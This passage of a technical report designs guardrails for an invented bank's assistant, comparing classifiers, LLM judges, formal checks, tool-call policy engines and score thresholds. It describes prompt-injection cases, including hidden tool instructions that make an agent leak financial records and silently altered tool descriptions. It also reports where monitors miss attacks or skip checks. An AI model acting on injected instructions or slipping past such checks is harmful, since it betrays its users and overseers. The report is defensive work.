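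Classifiers can also react to how a message looks instead of what it asks for. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in the role-play and odd formatting typical of jailbreaks. Specialised jailbreak detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of these, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose language models asked to judge harm. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the real jailbreaks, the highest rate in the test, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless look-alikes. A bank might reasonably block the look-alikes too, since few customers use role-play to ask about fees, but a company whose users write fiction could not.

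Prompt injection was an exception. The best general-purpose model caught 69.2% of injections, and two dedicated detectors caught more. PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false-block rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false-block rate of 14.4%. The comparison is a little unfair because the general-purpose models were asked to look for harm, not injected instructions. Still, PIGuard's result makes a small dedicated classifier the natural first choice for checking tool responses such as the bank's payment descriptions.

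### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the message and the rules in ordinary language, and returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. The bank can change a rule by editing a sentence, without collecting examples or training a model. A judge is therefore the obvious detector for the rule "the assistant may not tell a customer that a product suits her", because the rule depends on meaning and no vendor has a category for it.

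Any vagueness in the rules carries over into the judges' decisions. The messages they read may also contain instructions aimed at them. Detection rates vary widely between judges. Given the same short prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of the harmful inputs in BELLS-O, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6%. Newer or larger models in a family mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks, so a team can't rely on a general ranking to choose a judge.

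### Checks against source documents

A grounding check uses a model to estimate whether the retrieved passages support the draft answer and whether the answer addresses the customer's question. In AWS's version, a company can block or flag answers that contradict the passages, add information not found in them, or don't address the question.

A grounding check depends on the passages the search returns. If they include last year's fee table, an answer with last year's fee passes. A model that compares meanings may also overlook a small difference in a number, which matters in a bank. For fees, the bank can use a simpler check in which a pattern match extracts every amount, rate and deadline from the draft, and code searches for each one in the passage from the current fee table. This catches any figure the model made up but not a real figure attached to the wrong card, so the bank adds a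 grounding check for that.

### Formal checks

Neither of those checks tests the logic of rules whose conditions interact. Suppose the invented bank waives a late fee if the customer has no earlier late payment in the past 12 months and owes less than 100 euros. A customer writes that she has never been late before, and the draft answer states that the fee will be waived.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are meant for this. A language model first translates the company's written policy into logical statements with variables, a step known as autoformalisation. *VERAFI* (2025), which applies the method to financial agents, describes rules that pair each formal expression with a plain-language version. Here the rule would be that the fee is waived exactly when the customer has no earlier late payments and the balance is below 100 euros. At run time, a model translates the conversation into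 the same variables, recording the customer's statement that there were no earlier late payments and the assistant's answer that the fee is waived. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then looks for a case that fits the rule and the customer's statement but makes the answer false. A balance of 250 euros is such a case, so the answer doesn't follow. The application can look up the balance or ask for it.

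This is the only detector here that can give a reason for its result that a reviewer can check. But the proof covers only the translated rule. If the translation turned "and" into "or", the solver would approve answers that break the original rule, even with no error in its logic. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) cites earlier work on this weakness and adds that a language model can misreport the solver's result when putting it back into words. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that result quality depends on how well the customer has defined the policy, and introduces tools to improve the policy.

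Automated Reasoning checks support only US English, accept input documents of at most 50,000 characters, and add latency. AWS also warns that nested conditions and contradictions may not translate cleanly. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks return findings but never block, so the bank has to write the code that acts on those findings. They suit eligibility rules, fee waivers and deadlines, but AWS calls automated reasoning unsuitable for judgements such as whether an answer amounts to advice.

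### AdaGuard and rules supplied at run time

A fixed-category classifier learns its categories during training, while an LLM judge receives the rules with each message. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small judge, built at the US bank Capital One, that was trained specifically to apply rules that were not in its training data.

AdaGuard receives a user's message and a list of policies (called rules so far in this report), and returns "violation" or "compliance" for each one. Separate verdicts are useful because the invented bank wants a different response to each rule. From a single "block", the software couldn't determine whether to mask a number or decline a question about bonds. However, AdaGuard checks only users' messages, so it can't check the bank's rules on advice and fees, which apply to answers.

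The judge has three modes. With reasoning off, it gives its verdicts directly. With reasoning on, it first describes the request in the message, what each policy covers and how the two relate. In automatic mode, it labels each policy as easy or hard for that message and writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues used rewards to train a model to make this choice. Whenever the model chose to reason about a policy, they also had it judge the same policy without reasoning, and compared both verdicts with the correct one. They added 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and subtracted 1.25 if it spoiled a correct one. If both verdicts were right, the model received 1 point on a hard policy but only 0.8 on an easy one, because the reasoning was unnecessary. The model trained with this comparison reasoned about 32% of the policies in the held-out test,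 whereas without the comparison it soon reasoned about nearly all policies.

The results use a measure called F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really break a rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 50%. The table shows F1 averaged over five public safety benchmarks and the researchers' own test of unseen policies. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes and generates.

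| Detector | F1 (%) | Average latency (seconds) | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, reasoning off | 89.3 | 2.64 | 116 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on | 89.7 | 11.55 | 1,069 |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 90.3 | 7.45 | 669 |
| OpenAI's SafeGuard-20b, low reasoning | 90.5 | 8.12 | 199 |
| SafeGuard-20b, medium | 90.0 | 22.12 | 570 |
| SafeGuard-20b, high | 82.0 | 62.97 | 1,600 |
| Google's Gemma-4-26b, no guardrail training | 90.3 | 3.91 | 121 |
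| LlamaGuard-3-8b, fixed categories | 74.6 | 0.83 | 3 |

Automatic mode scored one point higher than no reasoning but took almost five seconds longer, which is too little gain for the delay in a live chat. Reasoning helped mainly on hard policies, where it raised F1 by 7 to 9 points in earlier versions of the model, and made little difference on easy ones. But near the end of training, it corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used on and changed about 17% from right to wrong.

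SafeGuard-20b also did worse with more reasoning, scoring 90.5 at its low setting and 82.0 at its high setting. This may be because long reasoning more often fails to end in a usable verdict. OpenAI made SafeGuard-20b from a general model, gpt-oss-20b, which returned no verdict on about a fifth of the input prompts in BELLS-O. Teams shouldn't assume that a higher reasoning setting is safer.

Gemma-4-26b, a general model, matched AdaGuard's best score in about half the time. AdaGuard's advantage is that it is smaller and needs much less memory. It also beat the fixed-category models by about ten points or more on the unseen policies, although those policies came from the same synthetic process as its training data. Kazemi Rad and colleagues say the next step is to test on policies from real deployments. The invented bank can't use any of these modes live, but it could run a reasoning judge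 overnight on logged conversations, where a delay of seconds doesn't matter and the written explanation helps reviewers.

### How Uber chose its detector

Uber's engineers had a tighter limit. They wanted nine in ten guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, because the guardrail checks every message and every answer. Pal and colleagues compared four architectures for enforcing an agent's allowlist and blocklist:

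- Embedding search turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and copies the verdict of the most similar stored examples. It was the fastest, but it coped badly with new kinds of request, and someone had to maintain examples for every agent.
- A fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data and worse on others, and needed retraining whenever an agent's scope changed.
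- A hybrid used embedding search for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It was accurate, but the team would have had to run two systems.
- An LLM judge that reads the lists was as accurate as the hybrid and simpler to run.

Uber chose the judge. The paper rates the architectures only as low, medium or high, so it is hard to tell how close the alternatives were. It does give figures for the choice of model, from tests on one representative agent. The ranges cover three sets of legitimate requests.

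| Model | Legitimate requests allowed | Out-of-scope requests allowed | Attacks allowed | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

The smallest model was the fastest, and it let through fewer attacks than the one Uber chose, partly because it blocked so much. It also blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests, which in the invented bank's chat would mean turning away more than 30,000 customer messages a day.

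The chosen model let through the most attacks of the five. Uber accepted this to keep false blocks at 1% or less and stay within its time limit. A bank that allows 300 milliseconds could consider Qwen3-VL-30B, which halves the missed attacks but would block up to 4% of legitimate requests. The chosen model is faster than models a quarter of its size. It is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

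### Getting a verdict in under 100 milliseconds

A language model processes its whole prompt in one pass, then generates its output one token at a time, with another pass for each token. Generating the output is usually the slow part. With reasoning off, for example, AdaGuard generated 116 tokens at 44 tokens a second, which accounts for all of its 2.64 seconds. Uber's judge outputs a one-word verdict that is a single token, so nearly all of its time is spent processing the prompt.

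Pal and colleagues then reduce how much text the model has to process for each message. Every prompt begins with the same instructions and lists, which make up about 93% of the tokens. The server stores the model's intermediate results for this shared beginning and reuses them, so it processes only the new message. This works only if the beginning is identical each time, so a developer who puts the customer's name or the time of day at the top of the prompt loses most of the benefit.

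On a single accelerator (a processor built for AI work) handling 5 to 50 requests a second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took longer than 100 milliseconds once traffic reached 30 requests a second. The invented bank's 100,000 messages a day average just over one a second. Even with two checks per message and a tenfold peak, it would need about 23 calls a second, so one accelerator would be fast enough, and a second could serve as a spare.

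Faster checks have drawbacks here too. A one-word verdict gives a reviewer no explanation. Uber also rejects any prompt above 4,096 tokens before it reaches the model, which affects 2.1% of its traffic. If the bank had the same share of overlong prompts and blocked each one, it would stop 2,100 messages a day because of their length.

The 40-fold difference between the latency figures for Uber's guardrail and AdaGuard doesn't show their relative speed, because the two were measured differently. Uber's figure is a 90th percentile for one model call, without network or application time, while AdaGuard's is an average per message. Uber's judge gives one verdict on everything, whereas AdaGuard writes one for each policy. Uber's test used one accelerator, and Capital One's used four Nvidia A100 chips. Results also varied within Uber's own tests, where the same model had a median of 95 milliseconds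 during model selection and about 20 in the later serving test. Latency depends on the whole set-up, so the bank has to measure it on its own set-up.

### What the checks cost to run

For a company of the bank's size, running costs are rarely decisive. At the prices Waibl and colleagues recorded, checking 100,000 inputs would cost about $6 with gpt-oss-120b, $13 with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on a rented chip, and $49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Processing many messages together lowers Qwen3Guard's cost to about 40 cents. These prices are for short prompts, and a judge that reads pages of rules with every message costs more unless the server reuses its processing of those rules.

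The types of detector differed more clearly in latency. Almost all the specialised models took less than half a second per prompt, and all but one of the general-purpose models took more. Some of the gap is network time, because most of the specialised models ran locally and the general-purpose ones ran on their vendors' servers. Among systems reached over a network, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast at judging harmful content.

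### Independent tests of commercial products

A company that buys a guardrail needs both error rates, measured on the same messages. Three tests from 2025 and 2026 provide them. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers three large, unnamed cloud platforms, with every filter on its strictest setting. It comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing security products. The paper's tests ended before 10 March 2025, so the platforms have probably changed since. Sendín ran about 80,000 Dutch prompts, mostly about security, through four products at or near their default settings. The third test, BELLS-O, uses plainly harmful and plainly harmless inputs.

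| Test | Product | False-allow rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 (input filters) | Platform 1 | 47% | 0.1% |
| | Platform 2 | 9% | 0.6% |
| | Platform 3 | 7% | 13.1% |
| Sendín | AWS | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| | Azure | 36.2% | 10.9% |
| | Cisco | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| | Google | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Waibl and colleagues | Lakera Guard | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 25.9% | 2.3% |
| | Azure (one run) | 47.1% | 1.7% |

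In Unit 42's test, Platforms 2 and 3 blocked nearly the same number of attacks, 112 and 114 of 123. But Platform 2 also blocked 6 of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Platform 3 blocked 131, 95 of them maths questions. At those rates, Platform 2 would turn away about 600 legitimate messages a day in the invented bank's chat, and Platform 3 about 13,000. A buyer who compared only the block rates for attacks would miss this difference.

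The ranking of products changes from test to test. Sendín found fewer false blocks with AWS than with Azure. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found the reverse on questions about the EU's AI Act, with average false-block rates of 28% for AWS Bedrock and 0.2% for Azure. A filter that flags almost nothing also has few false blocks, so Azure's low rate doesn't show that its filter is better. The two tests differed in language, subject and settings, any of which could explain the reversal.

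Cisco's product had the highest F1 in Sendín's test, at 0.845. His author biography mentions industry collaborations involving Cisco, among others, and ML6 wrote the test prompts. Another team should therefore repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking. F1 also depends on the share of harmful messages, which was 37% in this test. At that share, Google (0.802) scored well above Azure (0.700). If only 2% of messages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, both would score about 0.18, because Google wrongly blocks more harmless messages and those errors would lower F1 much more.

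Qwen3Guard blocked none of the 300 harmless prompts it was tested on, but Waibl and colleagues give a 95% interval for the false-block rate that reaches 1.3%. At that rate, the bank would see almost 1,300 false blocks a day. The prompts were also easy, with no borderline cases. These tests can help a bank draw up a shortlist, but it has to base its choice on tests with its own customers' messages.

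### "Up to 88%"

Vendors usually publish only one number. AWS advertises that Bedrock Guardrails can help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images, but doesn't give a false-block rate or a typical block rate alongside it. Suppose 2,000 of the invented bank's 100,000 daily messages were harmful. The guardrail would stop at most 1,760 of them. It could also stop anywhere from 100 to 13,000 legitimate messages, based on the lowest and highest rates in Unit 42's test.

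It's unclear what the 88% measures. The product page presents it as the share of harmful content blocked, but AWS's announcement calls it "accuracy", which normally means the share of all verdicts that are right. The two can differ widely. In a chat where 2% of messages are harmful, a guardrail that never blocks anything is 98% accurate, even though it blocks none of the harmful messages.

The "up to 99%" figure for Automated Reasoning checks has a similar gap. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives it as the accuracy at detecting correct responses. A check could recognise nearly every correct answer and still approve many wrong ones, and the bank needs to know how many wrong answers get through. Before signing a contract, the bank should ask the vendor for both error rates, the number and origin of the test messages, and the settings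 used.

### Detectors for the bank's three rules

The fictional bank uses several detectors, most of them simple. It uses a language model only for rules that depend on meaning. It leaves out formal checks for now because its customers write in several languages, but it may reconsider them for fee waivers. The times, invented for this example, are the bank's own measurements at the 90th percentile.

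| | Personal data | Investment advice | Invented fee information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main detector | Pattern match with checksum for card numbers; code that compares account numbers with the signed-in customer's | LLM judge that reads the written rule | Pattern match that extracts every figure, then a search for it in the fee table |
| Second detector | Personal-data recogniser for names and addresses | Reasoning judge, overnight, on a sample of logged answers | Grounding check that the figure belongs to the right card |
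| Input | Customer's message, tool response, draft answer | Draft answer and the customer's question | Draft answer and the current fee table |
| Output | Position and type of each match; whose account it is | Allow, block, or allow in part | Each figure that has no match |
| Likely failure | A card number spelled out in words | Advice phrased as a general remark | A real fee for the wrong card, if the grounding check misses it |
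| Time added | 40 ms | 120 ms | 250 ms |
| Unsuitable detector | LLM judge: slower, and unnecessary for a fixed format | Fixed-category classifier: no category for advice | LLM judge without the fee table: it cannot know the fee |

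## Controlling what an assistant does with tools

The hypothetical bank's three rules all concern text, but its assistant can also take actions. Suppose it can order replacement cards and tells a customer, "Your new card is on its way." This reply breaks none of the rules, even if the card is going to a stranger's home. The delivery address is set by an argument in the tool call, which the customer never sees.

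Microsoft describes an attack of this kind, in which hidden instructions reach an agent through one of its tools. The agent sends financial records to an outsider while giving the employee using it a normal-looking answer. Each step looks routine, and a check on the answer would not detect the attack.

Telling the model to follow the rules isn't enough either. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, about a common standard for connecting agents to tools, reports an internal test with 45 hostile and 15 legitimate prompts. More than a quarter of the hostile prompts succeeded against an agent whose only protection was written safety instructions. Microsoft published the figure to introduce its own toolkit, but the result is consistent with the known weakness of system prompts.

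### One card replacement

A customer of the invented bank writes that her card has cracked and asks for a new one to be sent to her new address. The model writes a request to the replacement tool with two arguments, the card and the delivery address. The application then has to decide whether to run the request.

The application identifies the customer from the login session and attaches the customer number itself, because a prompt injection could change any number that the model fills in.

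The application then looks up whether this assistant may order cards for this customer. The assistant may order one for an account holder, but not for her daughter, who can only view the account.

The code then checks the arguments. The card must belong to the signed-in customer, and the address must exist. The code also compares the address with the one on file, and in this case they differ. The customer may have moved, but a thief with a stolen password would also ask for a card at a new address.

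Limits cover patterns that a single call doesn't reveal. The bank allows one replacement per card a month, and none within seven days of a change of phone number, because a thief might change the number first to receive the bank's confirmation messages. The number change and the card replacement would each pass on their own. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit checked calls one at a time and did not detect attacks made up of permitted calls, so a team using it had to write such limits by hand.

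Because the address is new, the application holds the call and asks the customer to confirm it in the banking app, outside the chat. The confirmation screen copies the address from the tool call, since a summary written by the model could be wrong. If the model changes the address afterwards, she has to confirm again. If she signed in from an unfamiliar device, a bank employee must approve the order as well, because a thief may also control the app.

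Finally, the application logs the call, even if it was refused. The entry includes the customer, the tool, the arguments, the policy version, the verdict, the name of anyone who approved the call, and whether the bank sent the card.

### What fixed code can decide

Fixed code can handle almost all of this, because the answers are in the bank's records. The code gives the same result every time, and a reviewer can trace how it reached that result.

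Other questions can't be answered from a database field, such as whether the customer asked for a new card or only what one costs, or whether the idea of a replacement came from her or from text hidden in a payment description. These need a detector that reads the conversation. The bank lets the detector add restrictions, such as holding a tool call for approval, but never grant permission, because otherwise anyone who fooled it could order cards.

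Simple checks can enforce some rules that seem to require judgement, provided the application keeps the right records. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary there is fine until the agent has read a confidential document, after which the same action could leak it. Ordinary access control checks only whether the agent may post to Slack. A text classifier receives the message but may not have information on which tool is about to run or what the agent has read. If the application labels every document the agent reads, a one-line rule can stop the post.

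### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026 so teams could write such rules once and use them with different agent frameworks. ACS is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit and is in public preview, so details may change.

A team starts with a policy file that lists the checkpoints in use, the rules that apply at each, and where in the data to find what is being evaluated. It also lists each tool and its clearance level, any detectors to consult, and where to send approval requests. The team writes the rules in an authorisation language such as Rego or Cedar.

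When the assistant reaches a checkpoint, the bank's application pauses and sends ACS a snapshot, a structured record of the situation. For the card replacement, the snapshot would contain the tool's name and arguments, the customer's identity, earlier calls in the session, and labels on the data the assistant has read. ACS runs any listed detectors, adds their findings, evaluates the rules and returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. Transform replaces part of the content, for example to redact a number.

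The application has to enforce the verdict, because ACS doesn't block anything itself. ACS also keeps no record of earlier calls, so if the bank's developers leave past replacements out of the snapshot, it can't count them toward the monthly limit. If they forget to call ACS before one of the tools, no rules apply to that tool.

Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, meaning the same policy file, snapshot and detector findings always produce the same verdict. This applies to the rules but not the detectors, since a language model may classify the same message differently from one run to the next.

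The standard log records verdicts and reasons but leaves out tool arguments and personal data. This protects customers, but the bank couldn't use the log to find out where a card went, so it needs a separate record with restricted access.

Microsoft's reference document, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, defines the eight checkpoints listed earlier as a closed list, so a policy file can't add others. The launch announcement, *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026), mentions five, covering input, the language model, state, tool execution and output, but these are probably a simplified grouping of the eight.

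### The Unified Policy Architecture

In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (September 2026), Raghav, Pandi and colleagues describe a similar design, a rules engine built at their company, SuperAgentX AI. Like ACS, it keeps the rules outside the agent and takes structured requests. Each request specifies who is acting, the action, the resource and the context. The engine can allow an action, deny it or require approval, and can attach duties such as redacting data or notifying someone.

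UPA and ACS differ in what happens when rules conflict or none applies. In UPA, a deny rule overrides an approval rule, which overrides an allow rule, and the engine refuses any request that matches no rule. ACS leaves the default to whoever writes the policy.

Raghav and colleagues first tested the engine on nine hand-built cases, such as a deny rule that conflicts with an allow rule, and it returned the expected decision in all nine. With 1,000 rules, the median decision took 3.1 milliseconds. With 5,000 rules, the median rose to 17.2 milliseconds and the slowest 5% of decisions took more than 108 milliseconds, because the engine reads the rules one after another.

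Detectors were far slower. Adding Presidio, which recognises personal data, raised the average time to about 2.4 seconds, eight times what the hypothetical bank allows per checkpoint. This figure is rough, since Presidio and a second scanner together took less time than Presidio alone. The bank still has good reason to run the fixed rules first and call a slow detector only for requests that pass them.

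The paper's larger test, EAGBench, has 1,400 scenarios based on 70 business cases in seven fields, including banking, healthcare, and oil and gas. Each scenario has one correct outcome: allow, deny, human approval or reject. In one example, a purchase worth 1,500,000 exceeds a limit of 1,000,000, so the engine should ask the finance director to approve it. The engine's overall accuracy was 94.1%, which means it made about 83 wrong decisions.

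That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 83 errors let a forbidden action through. If all of them were needless refusals, the engine would be annoying but safe. A rules engine shouldn't make mistakes when its rules are complete and its requests are accurate, so probably either some rules were missing or some requests were inaccurate. UPA can use a language model to turn a user's words into a structured request, but the paper reports only one test case for that step. Raghav and colleagues created both the engine and the benchmark, and they give no score for a competing system. The test therefore shows that such an engine can cover many kinds of business rule, but a bank can't use it to predict its own error rate.

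### Failing open or closed

Sometimes a guardrail can't return a decision, perhaps because a detector has timed out. It fails open if the action goes ahead anyway and fails closed if the action stops. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) fails closed, according to its online documentation. Any error during evaluation produces a deny, and the application must also refuse an escalated action if it has no approval system to send it to. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, developers can test this by pointing the policy file at a tool name that doesn't exist, which makes ACS refuse the call.

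But a rule that doesn't match is not an error. The tutorial's sample policy denies emails to one outside domain and allows everything else by default, so an email to any other outside domain goes through.

The same gap could open at the bank without anyone noticing. Suppose its policy requires confirmation when the argument "address" differs from the address on file, and a developer renames the argument "delivery_address". The rule no longer matches anything. If the policy allows whatever no rule matches, cards go to new addresses without confirmation, and nothing in the log looks wrong. If it allows only the cases it describes, all replacements stop and customers complain the same day, which makes the failure much easier to find and repair.

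Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a May draft for the engine that ACS is replacing, contradicts itself on how to handle errors. One clause requires a refusal after any error, including a failure to reach an outside rules service. Under another, the engine skips any service that fails and, if they all fail, applies the default action, which is "allow" unless the team changes it. A buyer should therefore test this by switching a detector off rather than rely on the documentation. Strands Agents documents an integration with the same toolkit, and that integration does refuse when no rule matches.

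Refusing an action is sometimes riskier than allowing it. If the check on the freeze tool fails while a thief is using a stolen card, failing closed leaves the card active. The bank can undo a mistaken freeze in a minute, so it lets freezes fail open and makes replacements and unfreezing fail closed. In a similar example from Raghav and colleagues, an agent at a gas terminal may stop a gas transfer at once when sensors confirm a leak, but needs a supervisor's approval to restart it.

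### Whether influence reveals an attack

Authorisation rules can't detect when a hidden instruction, rather than the user, prompted a permitted action. Some detectors try to, by estimating which text influenced the tool call. They remove the user's request from the model's input and measure how much support the proposed call loses, then do the same for each piece of outside text. The score is the support lost without the user's request minus the support lost without the outside text, so a low score suggests an attack.

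But legitimate work also depends on outside text. For example, a user may ask an agent to send money to Alice and leave it to look up her account number. The number influences the transfer, but the user still chose Alice. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score can distinguish such a transfer from an attack.

The researchers built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. Within each case, they kept the authorised action the same and changed only the source of one necessary value, from the user's message to a legitimate tool. For comparison, they substituted an unauthorised action, such as a transfer to someone else. The scores came from two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B. The method came from CausalArmor, a guardrail they reconstructed from its published description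 because they had no access to the code.

With both models, the authorised action looked more like an attack in all 24 cases when its value came from a tool. Unauthorised actions also looked worse on average, so the score contained some information about attacks. But getting the value from a tool, which is harmless, lowered the score more than changing to an unauthorised action did. The harmless change lowered it by an average of 1.18 points with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma, which was 0.65 and 0.50 points more than the unauthorised change.

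A well-chosen threshold might still have separated the two, so Ahad and colleagues tested 386 settings per model, covering every score at which a verdict could change, the gaps between those scores, both extremes and zero. The table shows the main results. Each of the 24 cases has four harmless variants, for a total of 96. The last two columns compare 48 authorised actions with 48 unauthorised ones.

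| Model and threshold | Harmless variants flagged (of 96) | Authorised actions flagged (of 48) | Unauthorised actions flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, threshold at zero | 41 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama, no harmless variant flagged | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemma, threshold at zero | 53 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma, no harmless variant flagged | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemma, best balance of the two errors | 7 | 0 | 19 |

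When the threshold was set to allow no false alarms, the score missed 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. A threshold of zero caught most of them but also flagged around half of the harmless variants.

Ahad and colleagues recommend none of the thresholds they tried, but they don't call thresholds useless. Their 24 cases show that the effect exists but not how common it would be in a real deployment. The researchers also wrote the unauthorised actions themselves instead of letting the agents choose them, and their reconstruction of CausalArmor may differ from its actual code.

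For the invented bank, such a score would often flag legitimate calls and pass fraudulent ones. When a replacement card goes to the address on file, the address comes from a bank tool rather than from the user, so the call looks suspicious. A thief with a stolen password types the new address himself, so the call appears to follow the user's wishes. The score was designed to find injected instructions and could still help with those, but it can't replace the rule on new addresses.

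### What happens after a block

In the same paper, Ahad and colleagues also tracked what agents did after a call was blocked. They tested AttriGuard, a guardrail that checks whether an agent would still propose a call if outside text had less influence, on 14 tasks with 420 runs in total. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the guardrail and 2 of 70 with it. This is a clear benefit, although the researchers used one fixed hostile instruction and did not adapt it to the defence.

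In those runs, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of them the agent still did what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and in all nine the user never got the authorised result. The sample is small, but it suggests that falsely blocking an action can prevent the user from completing the whole task. A customer whose request is refused should therefore have another way to complete it, such as a link to the replacement form or a call from staff.

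The researchers also found a fault in the version they tested. After certain interventions, AttriGuard skipped its normal check on the next batch of tool calls, so 18 of 168 sensitive calls ran unchecked. Two of these produced the unauthorised outcome. A local fix restored the check. Teams usually test whether a guardrail blocks the bad call, but they would find this fault only if they also looked at the call after it.

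### What the controls cost

Strict monitoring can make an agent much less useful. Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, which uses a language model to check the text that influenced a tool call against written rules. On 200 inputs, it cut the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%. A company might accept that for an agent that moves large sums, but if an agent that replaces bank cards failed that often, customers would go back to phoning the bank.

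Part of the problem was that AgentWatcher stopped distinguishing authorised actions from unauthorised ones when the outside text conflicted with the user. It flagged all 48 actions in those cases, compared with 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones when the text and the user agreed. An attacker might be able to disrupt the service by planting conflicting text, though the researchers did not test this.

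Human approval takes up reviewers' attention. Suppose the invented assistant makes 30,000 tool calls a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 500 hours of staff time, and since nearly every call is legitimate, reviewers would soon approve them without reading. If staff instead review only new-address orders from unfamiliar devices, say 60 a day at three minutes each, the work takes three hours and each case warrants careful review. The bank can also measure reviewers' attention by adding a few test orders that a careful reviewer would refuse.

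Little evidence exists on how well human approval works. EAGBench measures how often the engine asks for approval, but Raghav and colleagues leave the question of how effective that approval is to later work. Based on its red team's tests of deployed agents, Microsoft lists bypassing human approval among the older risks that agents make worse.

Rules also need maintenance whenever a tool changes, and someone outside the company may make the change. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* describes a case where an outside supplier's tool keeps its name and visible summary but has new instructions in the full description that the model reads. A rule that identifies tools by name would treat the changed tool as the same one.

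Microsoft's May draft recommends comparing a fingerprint of each tool's content with a registered one and, in strict mode, blocking any tool that has no registered fingerprint. The bank's fingerprints should cover each tool's description as well as its code. Every legitimate update then stops the tool until someone reviews it, which is a burden if a supplier releases updates weekly. The bank limits this work by giving the assistant few outside tools and by requiring its own developers to submit each tool change with the matching rule change.

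## Setting thresholds and responses when both kinds of error are costly

Code that compares two delivery addresses returns a yes or a no, but most detectors that judge language return a score, so the hypothetical bank has to choose the score at which its guardrail acts. A lower threshold catches more violations but also stops more legitimate messages. The bank has to decide how many false blocks it will accept to prevent one false allow.

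### Confidence and severity

The bank first needs to know what the score measures, because some products grade how likely the content is to be harmful (confidence) and others grade how harmful it is (severity).

Amazon Bedrock's content filters grade content by how confident they are that it is harmful. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter set to HIGH strength blocks even content classified as harmful with LOW confidence, while one set to LOW strength blocks only HIGH-confidence findings. Foundry grades content by severity instead. In Microsoft's definitions, low-severity violence includes personal experiences of violence, and high-severity violence includes terrorist propaganda.

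A "medium" setting refers to the classifier's confidence in Bedrock and to the severity of the content in Foundry. A bank customer might write, "My ex hit me and took my card, please block it." Bedrock might classify this as violence with medium confidence, and a filter at medium strength would then block the message. The message has low severity by Microsoft's definitions, so Foundry's medium setting should let it through. If the bank moved from Foundry to Bedrock and kept its settings, it could start blocking messages from theft victims.

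Google's Gemini models return both a probability score and a severity score. In a sample record in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked answer has a 0.95 probability of being dangerous content (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium). By default, the API blocks an answer if either score reaches the chosen level, but the web console uses only the probability, so the same setting can have different effects in each.

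The names of the settings also run in opposite directions. The table includes Model Armor, Google's separate guardrail service.

| Product | What it grades | "Low" setting blocks | "High" setting blocks | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Confidence | High confidence only | Low confidence and above | High |
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity | Low severity and above | High severity only | Low |
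| Google Model Armor | Confidence | Low confidence and above | High confidence only | Low |

Microsoft's documentation adds to the confusion by labelling Foundry's Low setting "least restrictive", although that setting flags the most content. In the forum post *What is the right setting to allow severe content?*, a customer describes four hours with Azure support that failed to settle which way the scale ran (Kumar, 2025). A team can check this by sending a few messages of known severity through the guardrail each time it changes the setting.

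### The cost formula

Let p be the probability that a message breaks a rule, C_fb the cost of a false block and C_fa the cost of a false allow. If the guardrail blocks the message, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fb. If it allows the message, the expected cost is p × C_fa. Blocking is cheaper when

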